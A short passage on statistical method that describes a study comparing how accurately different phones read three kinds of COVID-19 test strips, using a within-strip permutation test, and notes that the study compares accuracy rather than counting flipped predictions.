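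For three kinds of COVID-19 test, researchers compared each phone's accuracy with that of other phones on the same strips. They then shuffled the phone labels within each strip 3,000 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. This design avoids the problem in the waste study, where one phone had photographed all the hardest items, but it still compares accuracy and doesn't count flipped predictions.
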